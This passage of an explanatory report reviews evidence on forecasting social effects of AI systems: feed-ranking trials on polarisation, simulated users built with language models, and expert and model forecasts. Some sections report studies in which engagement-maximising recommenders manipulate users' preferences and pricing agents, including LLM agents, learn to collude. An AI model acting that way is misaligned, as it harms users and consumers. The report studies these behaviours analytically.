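*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a more narrowly targeted trial with 1,256 X users in the summer before the same election. A language model flagged political posts that showed at least four of eight signs of hostility, such as support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party. After three days without changes, the researchers altered people's feeds for a week. In one experiment they moved flagged posts down, which cut the number people saw by 91%, and in the other they added more flagged posts.

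People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on the thermometer, and people who saw more became 2.5 points colder. The margins of error are wide, and the true effect of seeing fewer could be anywhere from 0.15 to about 4 points. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported feeling less angry and sad. These mood differences had disappeared by the survey after the trial, so the change in warmth might not have lasted either.

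The 2024 preprint found no significant change in how much people used X. The final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, participants with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

Piccardi's 2.1 points is the change in warmth towards the other party, whereas Stray's 1.5 points is the change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Stray and colleagues treat the two results as similar, but part of their change came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, so the effect on warmth towards the other party was smaller in their six-month trial than in Piccardi's one-week trial. One likely reason is that Piccardi's participants received a larger dose of the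 intervention. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people whose feeds contained at least some politics, asked them to use X every day in a browser and removed nearly all the posts they were targeting.

Academics working with Meta had earlier found no effect on polarisation. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on both platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Related trials that removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements also found no effect on polarisation.

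The most likely reason for the difference is that these trials changed other things. A chronological feed isn't designed to be less hostile. It showed people fewer uncivil posts on Facebook but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and these changes could have offset each other. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives a similar explanation.

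Small effects are also easy to miss. The estimate for each of the five rankings had a margin of error of about 0.035 standard deviations, larger than the average effect of 0.027. If the researchers had tested only Diverse Approval, they would have found no detectable effect.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer another explanation, which is that an algorithm's influence may persist after it is turned off. In their trial, switching X's algorithm on made people's views more conservative, but switching it off did not reverse the change. A combined measure of attitudes to policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations when people switched to the algorithmic feed, and by only 0.02 when others switched away from it. People who tried the algorithm had followed more conservative activists, so the share of posts from conservative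 accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. Most people in the Meta trials had already used an algorithmic feed for years, so turning it off may have come too late to undo its influence.

This could explain why the Meta trials found no change in political opinions, but not their results on affective polarisation, because Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on that in either direction. Their comparison also has a weakness: although the trial randomised who switched, people had chosen their original feeds themselves. Only 24% had picked the chronological feed, and they may have been easier to influence for reasons unrelated to their starting feed, although adjusting for age, education and other recorded differences did not change the result.

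Together, the trials suggest that analysts should base forecasts on what a new ranking will add to and remove from people's feeds, not on whether it is "algorithmic". Switching feeds can change people's opinions on policy without changing how they feel about the other party. Removing hostile posts seems to improve those feelings slightly. None of the trials supports forecasting that a new ranking will transform how the parties see each other within a few months.

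### Would full adoption do more?

Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarisation further if a platform adopts them for everyone. They give three reasons: the extension could not change feeds on phones, less polarised people share less polarising posts, and creators would adapt to what the new ranking rewards.

The argument about phones is the strongest, and it can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on the effect. The researchers recruited people who said they did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. If the effect is proportional to the share of a person's feed that changes, covering the rest would multiply it by a little over three at most, from 0.027 to about 0.09 standard deviations, which is still small. The estimate also depends on the volunteers being typical, but the researchers had to contact more than 250,000 people to find them, and those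 who kept the extension may have been unusually tolerant of an altered feed.

The spread of less polarising posts from one user to another probably has an effect in the direction the researchers expect, but the trial can't show how large it is, because fewer than 7,000 people had altered feeds and most of their friends had ordinary ones.

Journalists and politicians might write more constructively to reach more people, or they might learn to satisfy the program that scores their posts without becoming any less hostile. The researchers had to drop one measure meant to detect nuance because it mostly picked up the length of comments. If a platform had used it to rank posts, creators could have gained reach by writing longer ones.

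Stray and colleagues suggest that six months was long enough to measure lasting effects, because users usually adjust to a new ranking within about three months. That may be true of users in the trial, but creators had no reason to adjust to a change that reached so few people, and they may not have known about it.

User experience could also matter more after full release. A volunteer who disliked the altered feed could remove the extension to get the old feed back. If a whole platform changed, unhappy users would have to accept it or leave, and those who left would no longer see the posts meant to make them less hostile. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic therefore looks safer than Add News. It reduced polarisation by about as much, with no clear loss in user experience, although the trial was too small to show that either was better.

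A forecast for full adoption should therefore start from a reduction of between 0.03 and 0.09 standard deviations, but there is a real possibility that creators' responses will push the effect outside that range in either direction. A platform could narrow the range by giving the new ranking to everyone in some randomly chosen regions for a year, and tracking both what people feel and what local politicians and news outlets post. Outside researchers can't run such a trial without the platform's help. Members of the Ranking Challenge team are instead building software that will let users of Bluesky, a smaller social network, choose less hostile feeds. If enough users do, creators will have a reason to respond, but those users may be the people who least need such a feed.

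## Simulated users and simulated societies

A platform that can't or won't try a new ranking on a whole region can try it on simulated people. To build an *agent-based model*, an analyst specifies the agents, the system and its objective, the rules for how they affect one another, and the outcomes to record. The analyst then runs the model once with the old policy and once with the new one, and compares the results.

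*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, for example, simulates a system that suggests places to visit to drivers who differ in personality, income and willingness to follow advice. The simulation includes congestion, so drivers who follow a suggestion can slow everyone else down. The main outcome is how much a driver enjoys an outing, minus the time and money spent on it. The researchers can simulate the same day for the same driver with and without the suggestions, so they observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for that driver, which no trial can do. They can also give every driver the new system and measure the aggregate effect directly. However, these measurements are exact only for the simulated drivers.

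### A feedback loop among 100 users

Recommenders learn from behaviour that earlier recommendations have already influenced. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with 100 users whose tastes never change. In each round the platform adds ten new items, and every user picks one item they haven't had before. They choose the item with the highest value of

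n^(−0.8) × value the user expects from the item

where n is the item's place in the ranking. To beat the item in first place, an item in tenth place has to be worth more than 6.3 times as much to the user.

The researchers compared six recommenders, including a random one and an ideal one that ranked items by users' true tastes. They measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. When the platform trained its recommender only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal ranking, and then the difference faded. When it retrained after every round, every recommender except the random one made users' choices more alike than the ideal ranking did. This difference kept growing, with no matching gain for users. The users who did worst generally had choices closest to those of their nearest neighbour.

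An analyst who tested a ranking without retraining it would therefore miss most of the problem. The simulation is less useful for judging whether recommenders are worth having. Its users know about 98% of an item's value before they choose it, so they would choose almost perfectly if they ignored the ranking. This leaves out most of a recommender's purpose, which is to help people find things they didn't know they would like.

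### Systems that change what people want

A system that maximises engagement over months may gain by changing users' tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate such shifts before release.

The researchers use logs of what users saw and chose to train a model that estimates a user's current preferences. Nobody can observe preferences, so they assume a formula that links preferences to choices, and judge the model by how well it predicts the choices in the logs. To forecast a new policy's effects, they take a user's history, let the new policy pick the next items, and have the model simulate the user's choice. They then add that choice to the history and repeat the process.

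The analyst then has to decide which shifts are bad. Carroll and colleagues instead name two paths they consider fairly safe, one where a user's tastes stay the same and one where they change as they would under a feed of random items. They score the items a user picks under the new policy by how well they suit the tastes the user would have had on each path. The table shows the results for simulated users.

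| System's objective | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement plus the other two scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second system got the most engagement, by leading users to items that had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The third avoided this, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but most companies would resist it.

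The researchers calculated these scores from the simulated users' true rules of behaviour. A company would have only the model it had learned from its logs. For the second system, that model estimated the last two scores at 1.28 and 2.05, although both were negative. It still ranked the third system higher, but underestimated the gap between their total scores, at 6.0 instead of 9.7. That is accurate enough for choosing between the two systems if engagement doesn't matter, but not for deciding whether avoiding the shift is worth 30% of engagement.

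Carroll and colleagues haven't tested the method on real people. They also designed their simulated users so that some tastes were easier to satisfy than others, which gave the system a reason to manipulate them. The results show that a system can exploit such an opportunity, but not how often one exists on real platforms. A random feed also moved users' tastes, so it isn't neutral.

### Pricing programs that learned not to compete

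Economists simulated the effect of pricing programs on competition before anyone had measured it in a real market. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had programs set prices against each other in a standard model of a market with few sellers. Each program used Q-learning, which means it kept updating its estimates of the long-term profit from each price in each situation, and mostly charged the price with the highest estimate. The programs could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price.

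The pricing programs in the simulation kept prices high by punishing rivals that undercut them. Suppose two shops each earn 10 a week at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 for one week, and then a price war leaves each with 6 a week. If the war lasts one week, the shop that undercut earns 21 over two weeks instead of 20, so it gains. If the war lasts two weeks, it earns 27 over three weeks instead of 30, so it loses. The programs learned to punish undercutting for a limited period and then gradually return to high prices. The result held when sellers had different costs or faced different demand, and when the number of sellers changed.

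If real programs behave this way, profit margins should rise only where competing sellers both use them. A program that was just better at reading demand would also help a seller with no competitors. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers didn't know when each station adopted the software, so they inferred the date from abrupt changes in how the station set its prices. Stations that chose the software might have differed from the rest anyway, so the researchers used adoption by a station's headquarters to isolate the software's effect. In a 2021 version of the paper, they found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In the 2020 version, they found that in areas with two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the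 software and rose 28% when both did.

The simulation would lead an analyst to expect this result, and a trial at one station per town would have missed it. The result doesn't prove that the stations' software works like Calvano's programs, because the researchers inferred from prices that the stations were using software. Prices can also rise for other reasons. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites work by Brown and MacKay in which all sellers' prices rise when only some of them adopt faster pricing technology. The simulation also didn't forecast anything like the 28% figure.

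Sellers can now let language models set their prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which Fish and colleagues found that such agents can reach high prices without instructions to collude. Most simulations have similar agents compete, but real sellers will use different models and instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain. In the example of the two shops, suppose a shop values money in each week at 90% of money in the week before. A two-week price war then costs it 4 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 6.84, more than the 5 it gains by undercutting. If the shop uses 60% instead, the war costs only 3.84, so it will undercut.

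*Who Leads and Who Collects* points out that most of this research also covers markets with two sellers. Experiments with people show that collusion gets harder as sellers are added, so a simulation of two identical programs is probably close to the worst case.

### Nearly 14,000 artificial Twitter users

A formula can represent a choice between prices, but not how someone will react to a post about immigration. Researchers increasingly use language models as agents because a model can read real posts and write replies.

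*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, November 2026) tested ways to get people to engage with reliable news. The researchers created 15,000 agents with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and gave each a name, username, age, gender and level of education. In each of 20 rounds, an agent saw a feed of 40 real Twitter posts and could like, comment, repost or follow. It remembered the last five rounds. The researchers dropped agents that never reacted, which left 13,835.

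The researchers randomly assigned the agents to five versions of the feed. The last column of the table gives the estimated share of agents' reactions that went to news.

| Feed | News as a share of posts | News as a share of reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added in random places | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added in random places | 11.2% | 12.0% |
| Two added under celebrities' names | 6.2% | 15.0% |
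| Two added in first and third place | 6.2% | 40.8% |

Moving news to the top, or *upranking* it, had a far larger effect than adding news or using a celebrity's name. But the agents reacted mostly to whatever was at the top of the feed. In the unchanged feed, they reacted to 85% of the ordinary posts in first place and to 0.7% of those in eleventh place or lower. News in first place got no more reactions than other posts in that position. The jump to 40.8% was therefore mostly due to position, and is little evidence of how much news appealed to the agents.

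People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they do so because they scroll down and then stop, whereas the model receives all 40 posts as one long text. Language models tend to treat the beginning of a long text differently from the middle. Li and colleagues warn against taking the size of the upranking effect literally. They suggest separating a post's rank in the feed from its place in the text the model reads, which would show how much of the effect comes from the model.

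### The check against real people

Li and colleagues compared part of their simulation with a field experiment in which Yu and colleagues (2024) nudged YouTube's recommendations towards news. The two studies added different amounts of news, so Li and colleagues divided the increase in news as a share of activity by the increase in news as a share of what people or agents were shown.

| | Rise in news shown (points) | Rise in news activity (points) | Ratio |
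|---|---|---|---|
| People on YouTube | 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |
| Agents, two posts added | 4.93 | 6.55 | 1.33 |
| Agents, four posts added | 9.86 | 10.98 | 1.11 |

The ratios look close, but the test is easy. An agent that reacted to posts at random would score 1, because the share of news in its reactions would rise exactly as fast as the share of news in its feed. The result for four posts is closer to 1 than to the human result.

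The human ratio is also less certain than it looks. Yu and colleagues reported a rise of about 8.73 points in news recommendations. Li and colleagues recalculated the rise as 11.99 points from the same data, so that it would cover the same days and users as the outcome. Their reason is sensible, but the original figure would give a human ratio of 1.87, well above both simulated ratios.

The studies also measured different outcomes, with Yu and colleagues tracking which videos people watched and the simulation counting likes, comments, reposts and follows. Someone can watch the news every night without ever pressing "like". Unlike the simulated feed, YouTube also adjusted its recommendations based on what its users watched.

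Li and colleagues could check only the two versions that added news in random places against human data, because they knew of no comparable human study of upranking or celebrity names. The 40.8% figure therefore remains unchecked. The simulation also did not measure whether news made the feed better to use. When Stray and colleagues added news to real people's feeds, the users' experience got worse.

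### Whole societies of language models

The simulated users in that study did not interact with one another. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small social network whose agents could follow one another and write posts. They based 500 agents on respondents to an American election survey and ran each design five times, for 10,000 steps each time.

The network soon developed the problems people complain about in real ones. By the paper's index of partisan sorting, about 92% of follows among the two parties' supporters went to an agent's own side. The most-followed tenth of agents had at least three quarters of all followers. More partisan agents had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

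Larooij and Törnberg then tested extreme versions of six remedies. A chronological feed cut the largest following from 203 to 56 but strengthened the link between partisanship and influence. Promoting posts that showed empathy and reasoning weakened that link and lowered the share of follows between users of the same party to about 87%, but it concentrated attention on fewer posts. Showing agents more posts from the other party changed little.

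They conclude that social media's problems can arise without recommendation algorithms and may be rooted in how networks grow. This is plausible for partisan sorting, which the chronological feed didn't reduce. It's less convincing for unequal attention, because half of each agent's original feed consisted of widely reposted posts from strangers. Selecting posts this way is itself a simple recommendation algorithm, and removing it shrank the largest following by nearly three quarters.

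*PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that A/B tests find harm only after real users have suffered it, and presents a simulator for X and the Chinese platform Weibo that searches for a good policy automatically. The agents are trained on real users' behaviour. A learning program then tries out interventions on them and favours those that score well, for example at getting people with opposing views to interact. Automatic search makes errors in the agents more dangerous because of Goodhart's law, with the simulator as the proxy. If simulated users are too easily won over by polite disagreement, the program will build a policy around that error.

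Simulated societies can also be used to study chatbots, for which long-term human data are scarce. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (Tamai and Dan, 2026) simulates 20 students who chat, quarrel and confide in friends according to fixed rules. A student under stress may consult a chatbot that has one of six response styles. A second language model then reads the conversation and sets how much it changes the student's stress, happiness, self-reliance, sociability and dependence on AI.

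In all ten separate simulated classrooms, a chatbot that affirmed whatever students said left them less self-reliant and more dependent on AI after 50 days than students without a chatbot. A chatbot that concentrated on solutions made no consistent difference. Nobody knows how large the second model's changes should be, so Tamai and Dan repeated the runs with the changes scaled down. When the changes were 30% of their original size, the effects on self-reliance and dependence kept their direction, but the affirming chatbot's small reduction in stress became an increase.

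The simulation's rules explain why. Confiding in a friend usually lowers a student's stress by 0.12, so the student gains by choosing the AI if a chat with it lowers stress by 0.20, but would do better with the friend if the chat lowers it by only 0.06. The rules also help explain the loss of self-reliance, because without a chatbot a student's self-reliance can only rise or stay the same. Tamai and Dan point this out and say that their results don't measure effects on people. The simulation is most useful for suggesting that a human trial should test whether people who talk to a chatbot talk less to their friends.

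### Can language models stand in for people?

One objection is that the agents are too similar. In the study by Li and colleagues, differences in education had little effect compared with differences between feeds, and the feeds affected every group in much the same way. This could mean that the interventions work for everyone, or that the model, which answered 13,835 times, didn't vary its answers enough from one simulated person to another. Li and colleagues cite evidence that language models' answers vary less than people's. An analyst can't rely on such agents to predict whether a few users will lose badly while most gain.

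Adding agents that run on the same model doesn't make a forecast more accurate. If the model overreacts to posts at the top of a feed, all the agents do too, and the error won't average out. The narrow margins of error in such studies reflect only how precisely researchers have measured the model, which may still behave differently from people.

Results can also depend on wording. Li and colleagues told their agents to engage with posts they found relevant or interesting, which may make the agents more active than the many people who only scroll. In the classroom simulation, a label describing the type of conversation influenced the second model's judgements.

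Defenders reply that a simulation only has to pick the most promising of many ideas for a human trial, so it can be useful even if it gets the size of every effect wrong, as long as it ranks them correctly. That is reasonable when the errors affect all the options equally. They didn't in the news study, because the model tended to react to the top of a feed, which favoured upranking over every other option.

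Training agents on real behaviour helps, but it may not solve the problem. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) had a small model imitate X users' replies and scored how far its wording overlapped with the real replies, from 0 to 1. Further training on users' posts raised the score from 0.019 to 0.239 for English, but only from 0.005 to 0.021 for German. They want researchers to report a measure of realism like this beside every simulation's findings, taken from the setting the simulation is meant to represent.

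A record of what a person has done is also more useful for simulating them than a description. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, found that models predicted a user's next comment better from up to 29 earlier exchanges than from a written profile. Even with those exchanges, the predicted comments often got the meaning wrong. For example, when someone complained about a meeting that could have been an email, the real user sympathised, but the trained model replied that the person should be grateful for having a job. For comments in Luxembourgish, training made the replies closer to real ones in length but further from them in meaning.

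An analyst doesn't need to predict every comment, and bigger models may do much better than the small ones in these studies. But testing whether a model sounds like a user doesn't establish whether it would respond to a new policy as a user would.

### What would count as a convincing test

The right starting point, as Li and colleagues suggest, is to publish a simulation's predictions before running the experiment on people. Researchers then can't adjust the agents until they match the human results. The results also can't already be in the model's training data, as they could be with any published experiment.

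The simulation and the trial should measure the same outcome, in the same kind of people, over the same period. The simulator should predict the size of each effect as well as its direction, because direction alone can be too easy to predict. All five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested pointed towards less polarisation, so a simulator that always predicted "less" would have got every direction right. The test should therefore also include policies that have no effect or backfire, and the simulator should have to beat simple baselines, such as an agent that clicks at random or one that considers only a post's position. Researchers should repeat the simulation with different models and instructions, and report how much the results vary.

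The human trial has to be large enough to test the simulator. The trial of those five rankings had more than 9,000 participants and was still too small to show which of two simulators had ordered the rankings correctly.

Passing would show that a simulator can predict how people react when hardly anyone else has the new policy. Predictions about full release need to be tested in places where everyone has switched, like the German towns where both petrol stations had bought the software.

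## How accurate social forecasts have been

The accuracy of social forecasts depends heavily on what is being predicted. People have been bad at predicting how one person's life will go, and not much better at predicting where a whole society is heading. They have been far more successful at predicting how much an intervention will change an average, which is what most trials measure.

### One person's life

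In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict how life would turn out for American children and their families (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The teams used a study that had followed several thousand children from birth, and received thousands of facts about the families, collected up to the child's ninth birthday. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether it had faced eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken job training. The organisers gave the teams these outcomes for some families to train their models on, and kept the rest hidden for scoring.

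The score was

R² = 1 − (model's squared error) / (squared error from predicting the average for everyone)

so 0 means no better than predicting the average and 1 means perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple benchmark did almost as well with four facts: the mother's race, education and marital status, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

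About 6% of families in the training data had faced eviction, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measuring predictive accuracy. If a model's probabilities are right on average, an R² of 0.05 means it gave the families who later faced eviction an average risk of about 11%, and everyone else about 6%. A model that predicted "no eviction" for every family would be right about 94% of the time but would identify none of the families who faced eviction.

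The size of the errors depended much more on the family than on the technique, so a better algorithm would probably not have helped much. To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from the study for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They suggest that the causes may apply broadly. One limit is that records ending at age nine can't include an accident or a divorce at age twelve.

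Some outcomes are easier to predict. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. But language models still struggle to stand in for particular people. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which "digital twins" failed to reproduce the views of the individuals they imitated.

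Predicting a chatbot's effect on one user is harder than making any of these forecasts, because an analyst must predict both whether the user will be lonely next year, for example, and whether the chatbot will be the cause.

### Where a society is heading

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments on forecasting trends in the United States. The 12 monthly series included life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each party, and racial and gender bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams of social scientists received 39 months of data and forecast the next 12 months, starting in May 2020. Six months later, 120 teams forecast the remaining months with newer data.

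The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with three methods that use no social science: the historical average, a random walk (which adds random steps like those in the past to the latest value), and a straight line through past data. The scientists were clearly more accurate than all three methods for only one of 12 series in the first tournament, and for five in the second. For political polarisation in the second tournament, the straight line's error was about half the scientists' error.

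The scientists did no better overall than 802 members of the public, although they were more accurate on life satisfaction, polarisation and gender bias. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, mixed disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data.

These results may understate how well social scientists can forecast in calmer times, because the first year of a pandemic was unusually hard to predict. But an analyst forecasting the effects of a new AI system can't assume that conditions will be stable.

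### The average effect of an intervention

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) tested how well experts could predict the effects of incentives on a deliberately dull task. Nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, each with one of 18 incentives, such as a bonus per 100 points or a comparison with other workers. The researchers told 208 academic experts the results for three of the incentives and asked them to predict the results for the other 15. To prevent leaks, the researchers did not look at the full results until they had collected the forecasts.

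DellaVigna and Pope found that the experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results across the 15 incentives. The average was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts, because averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person. Averaging just five experts' forecasts gave much of this improvement. Professors with more citations were no more accurate, and neither were people who had worked on the type of incentive in question.

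*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post planned studies for others to forecast. The platform had collected 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. The average forecast was a good guide to the actual effect. However, forecasters overestimated effects on average, and averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. Forecasters who were more confident were also less accurate.

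A known exaggeration is fairly easy to correct. If past forecasts have been twice as large as the results, an analyst can halve the next one. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts in this way and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before. A company could do the same with its own staff's predictions if it recorded them before each A/B test, which would take almost no effort.

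### Asking a language model

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 respond to survey experiments as if it were many different Americans. They predicted each effect by comparing the simulated answers between versions of the experiment. Across 476 effects from 70 experiments, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

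GPT-4 might have been repeating published results from its training data. To check this, the final version of *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026) separately analyzed experiments that had not been published or posted before that data ended. The correlation between predicted and actual results remained high. It was lower in a second set of 15 "megastudies", large trials that each compare many interventions, but still similar to the correlation for pooled expert forecasts.

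Forecasts can correlate highly with real effects and still be the wrong size, because doubling every forecast leaves the correlation unchanged. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, and that combining its forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

Newer models predict the size of effects much better. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked the models to predict the effects directly. One question was how a group of pricing schemes would change the share of a shop's visitors who bought something, which is similar to what a company would ask about a pricing program.

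The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released after its training data ended. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Its average squared error was 47% lower than that of a forecast of no effect. When a forecast was 0.10 higher, the actual effect was about 0.086 higher on average, so the forecasts were only slightly exaggerated.

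The models probably had no access to the papers' results. They had no internet access, and Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had already appeared in talks, abstracts or the press. The models also had to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the papers in the study, but recognised some results from papers that Vivalt had excluded. After Vivalt dropped up to half the papers, starting with those each model had forecast best, the models still beat the average of the other papers.

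Whether this accuracy is enough for an AI objective depends on how large the objective's effects are. The five feeds that Stray and colleagues tested reduced polarisation by an average of 0.027 standard deviations, and six weeks without Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060. A typical error of 0.053 is about twice the first effect and nearly as large as the second. The models may make smaller errors when effects are small, and their errors were larger where they gave wider ranges, so the ranges partly indicate which effects are hard to predict. But for a feed ranking, predicting no effect is already a strong baseline.

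The results in Vivalt's sample may also be easier to predict than the effects a company needs to forecast. The sample covers well-documented studies, and the main analysis includes only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions drawn from their plans, mostly because the rest had no clear matching result. Few of the results were negative, presumably because researchers test things they expect to help. A company most needs warning of unintended effects, like the extra late-night viewing caused by videos telling people to go to bed.

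### Two vaccination trials

Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*. They used language models to simulate the participants in two trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants set aside for scoring. Four models trained on related trials and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

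The researchers then trained the models on a pilot consisting of a fifth of each trial's own sample. The table compares the resulting forecasts with two that need no language model, using the typical error (root-mean-square error) in percentage points across each trial's interventions.

| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on the pilot | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| The pilot's own results | 1.7 | 11.9 |
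| No effect from anything | 2.3 | 10.2 |

Chance variation in the trials' results alone could produce errors of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana. We therefore can't use the trials to distinguish a model that had learned the interventions' effects from one that had learned nothing about them. The trained models reproduced overall vaccination rates well, so an analyst who checked only those rates would have trusted the models too much.

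Without any extra training, GPT-4o estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points, which matches the published estimate. The trial came out before the model was trained, so the match may be due to memorization. But training on a trial doesn't guarantee that a model can reproduce its results. OLMo 2 failed to do so even though the Swedish trial was in its training data.

The difference from Vivalt's results probably has several causes. Batistoni and colleagues used older or much smaller models. They also asked for one participant's chance of vaccination at a time, so an effect of a few percentage points had to be calculated from thousands of answers that were often wrong by far more. A forecast of no effect was also hard to improve on in Sweden, where four of the five interventions did very little. That forecast's error of 2.3 points is roughly 0.05 standard deviations, so even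 GPT-6 Astra might not have done better. For now, an analyst should ask a strong model to predict the effect directly, and compare the model's past accuracy with that of always forecasting zero.

### Which questions about an objective are easier

Forecasters are fairly good at predicting the average effect of a well-described change on users in its first few weeks. McFadden, forecasting railway use, and Todd and Wolpin, forecasting school attendance, also predicted average responses to a specific change. A description of which posts would rise and fall is much more useful to a forecaster than "raise the weight on replies from 5 to 20", which doesn't show what users will see.

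The effects of a full release are harder to predict than the results of a trial, and better forecasts of trials won't solve that problem. In the earlier example of creators adapting to a new ranking, someone who predicted the small trial perfectly would have advised against a launch that would have made users more satisfied.

Predicting how political parties and publishers will behave a year after a launch is more like predicting the trends in the tournaments. It is easier in one way, because the analyst needs to predict only the difference the ranking makes, so a pandemic that would have the same effect under either ranking cancels out. But nobody can observe that difference directly, so forecasters can't learn from their mistakes as they can with trials. AI may help predict the trend itself. Vivalt cites a July 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI models have probably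 matched the best human forecasters on its forecasting test.

The hardest of these questions is which users a system will harm. A company may be able to forecast a chatbot's average effect on teenagers, but the Fragile Families results suggest that it will do badly at predicting which few will come to depend on the chatbot. A safeguard for all teenagers is therefore safer than one that relies on a risk score.

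### When getting the order right is enough

Like a simulation, a forecast that gets the sizes of effects wrong can still help a company choose which ideas to test, as long as it ranks them correctly. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the online workers guessed the level of effort less accurately than the experts did, but their average forecast ranked the 15 incentives better, with a rank correlation of 0.95 against the experts' 0.83. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) apply different standards to simulated participants when the research is only exploratory.

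Forecasts that rank benefits correctly but misjudge their size are useful for choosing what to test, but they can lead a company to launch the wrong feed. Suppose feed A reduces hostility by 0.05 and feed B by 0.03, but A also has a drawback that the company knows accurately from its logs and counts as equal to 0.03 of hostility. B is better, with a net benefit of 0.03 compared with 0.02 for A. A forecaster who doubled both reductions would still rank them correctly but would prefer A, by 0.07 to 0.06.

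Some human data can reduce such errors. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), calibrating a model with a quarter of the human responses halved its typical error for experiments on individuals, from 0.224 to 0.112. Halving every forecast would take less work, but it works only if the forecasts exaggerate every option about equally, which was probably not true of the simulated Twitter users.

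The ranking of options is also harder to predict when the options are similar. The incentives in the key-pressing task varied widely, but the effects of Stray and colleagues' five feeds were too close together for their trial to rank reliably.

The best order for testing changes may also differ from their ranking by average forecast. A company looking for a big improvement should favour ideas that might do very well, since it can drop the failures after a trial. In Vivalt's data, ranking effects by the optimistic end of each forecast instead of its average changed between 21% and 40% of the top tenth. A company checking for harm should first test the changes that look most damaging at the pessimistic end of their forecasts.

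## When the law requires analysis before release

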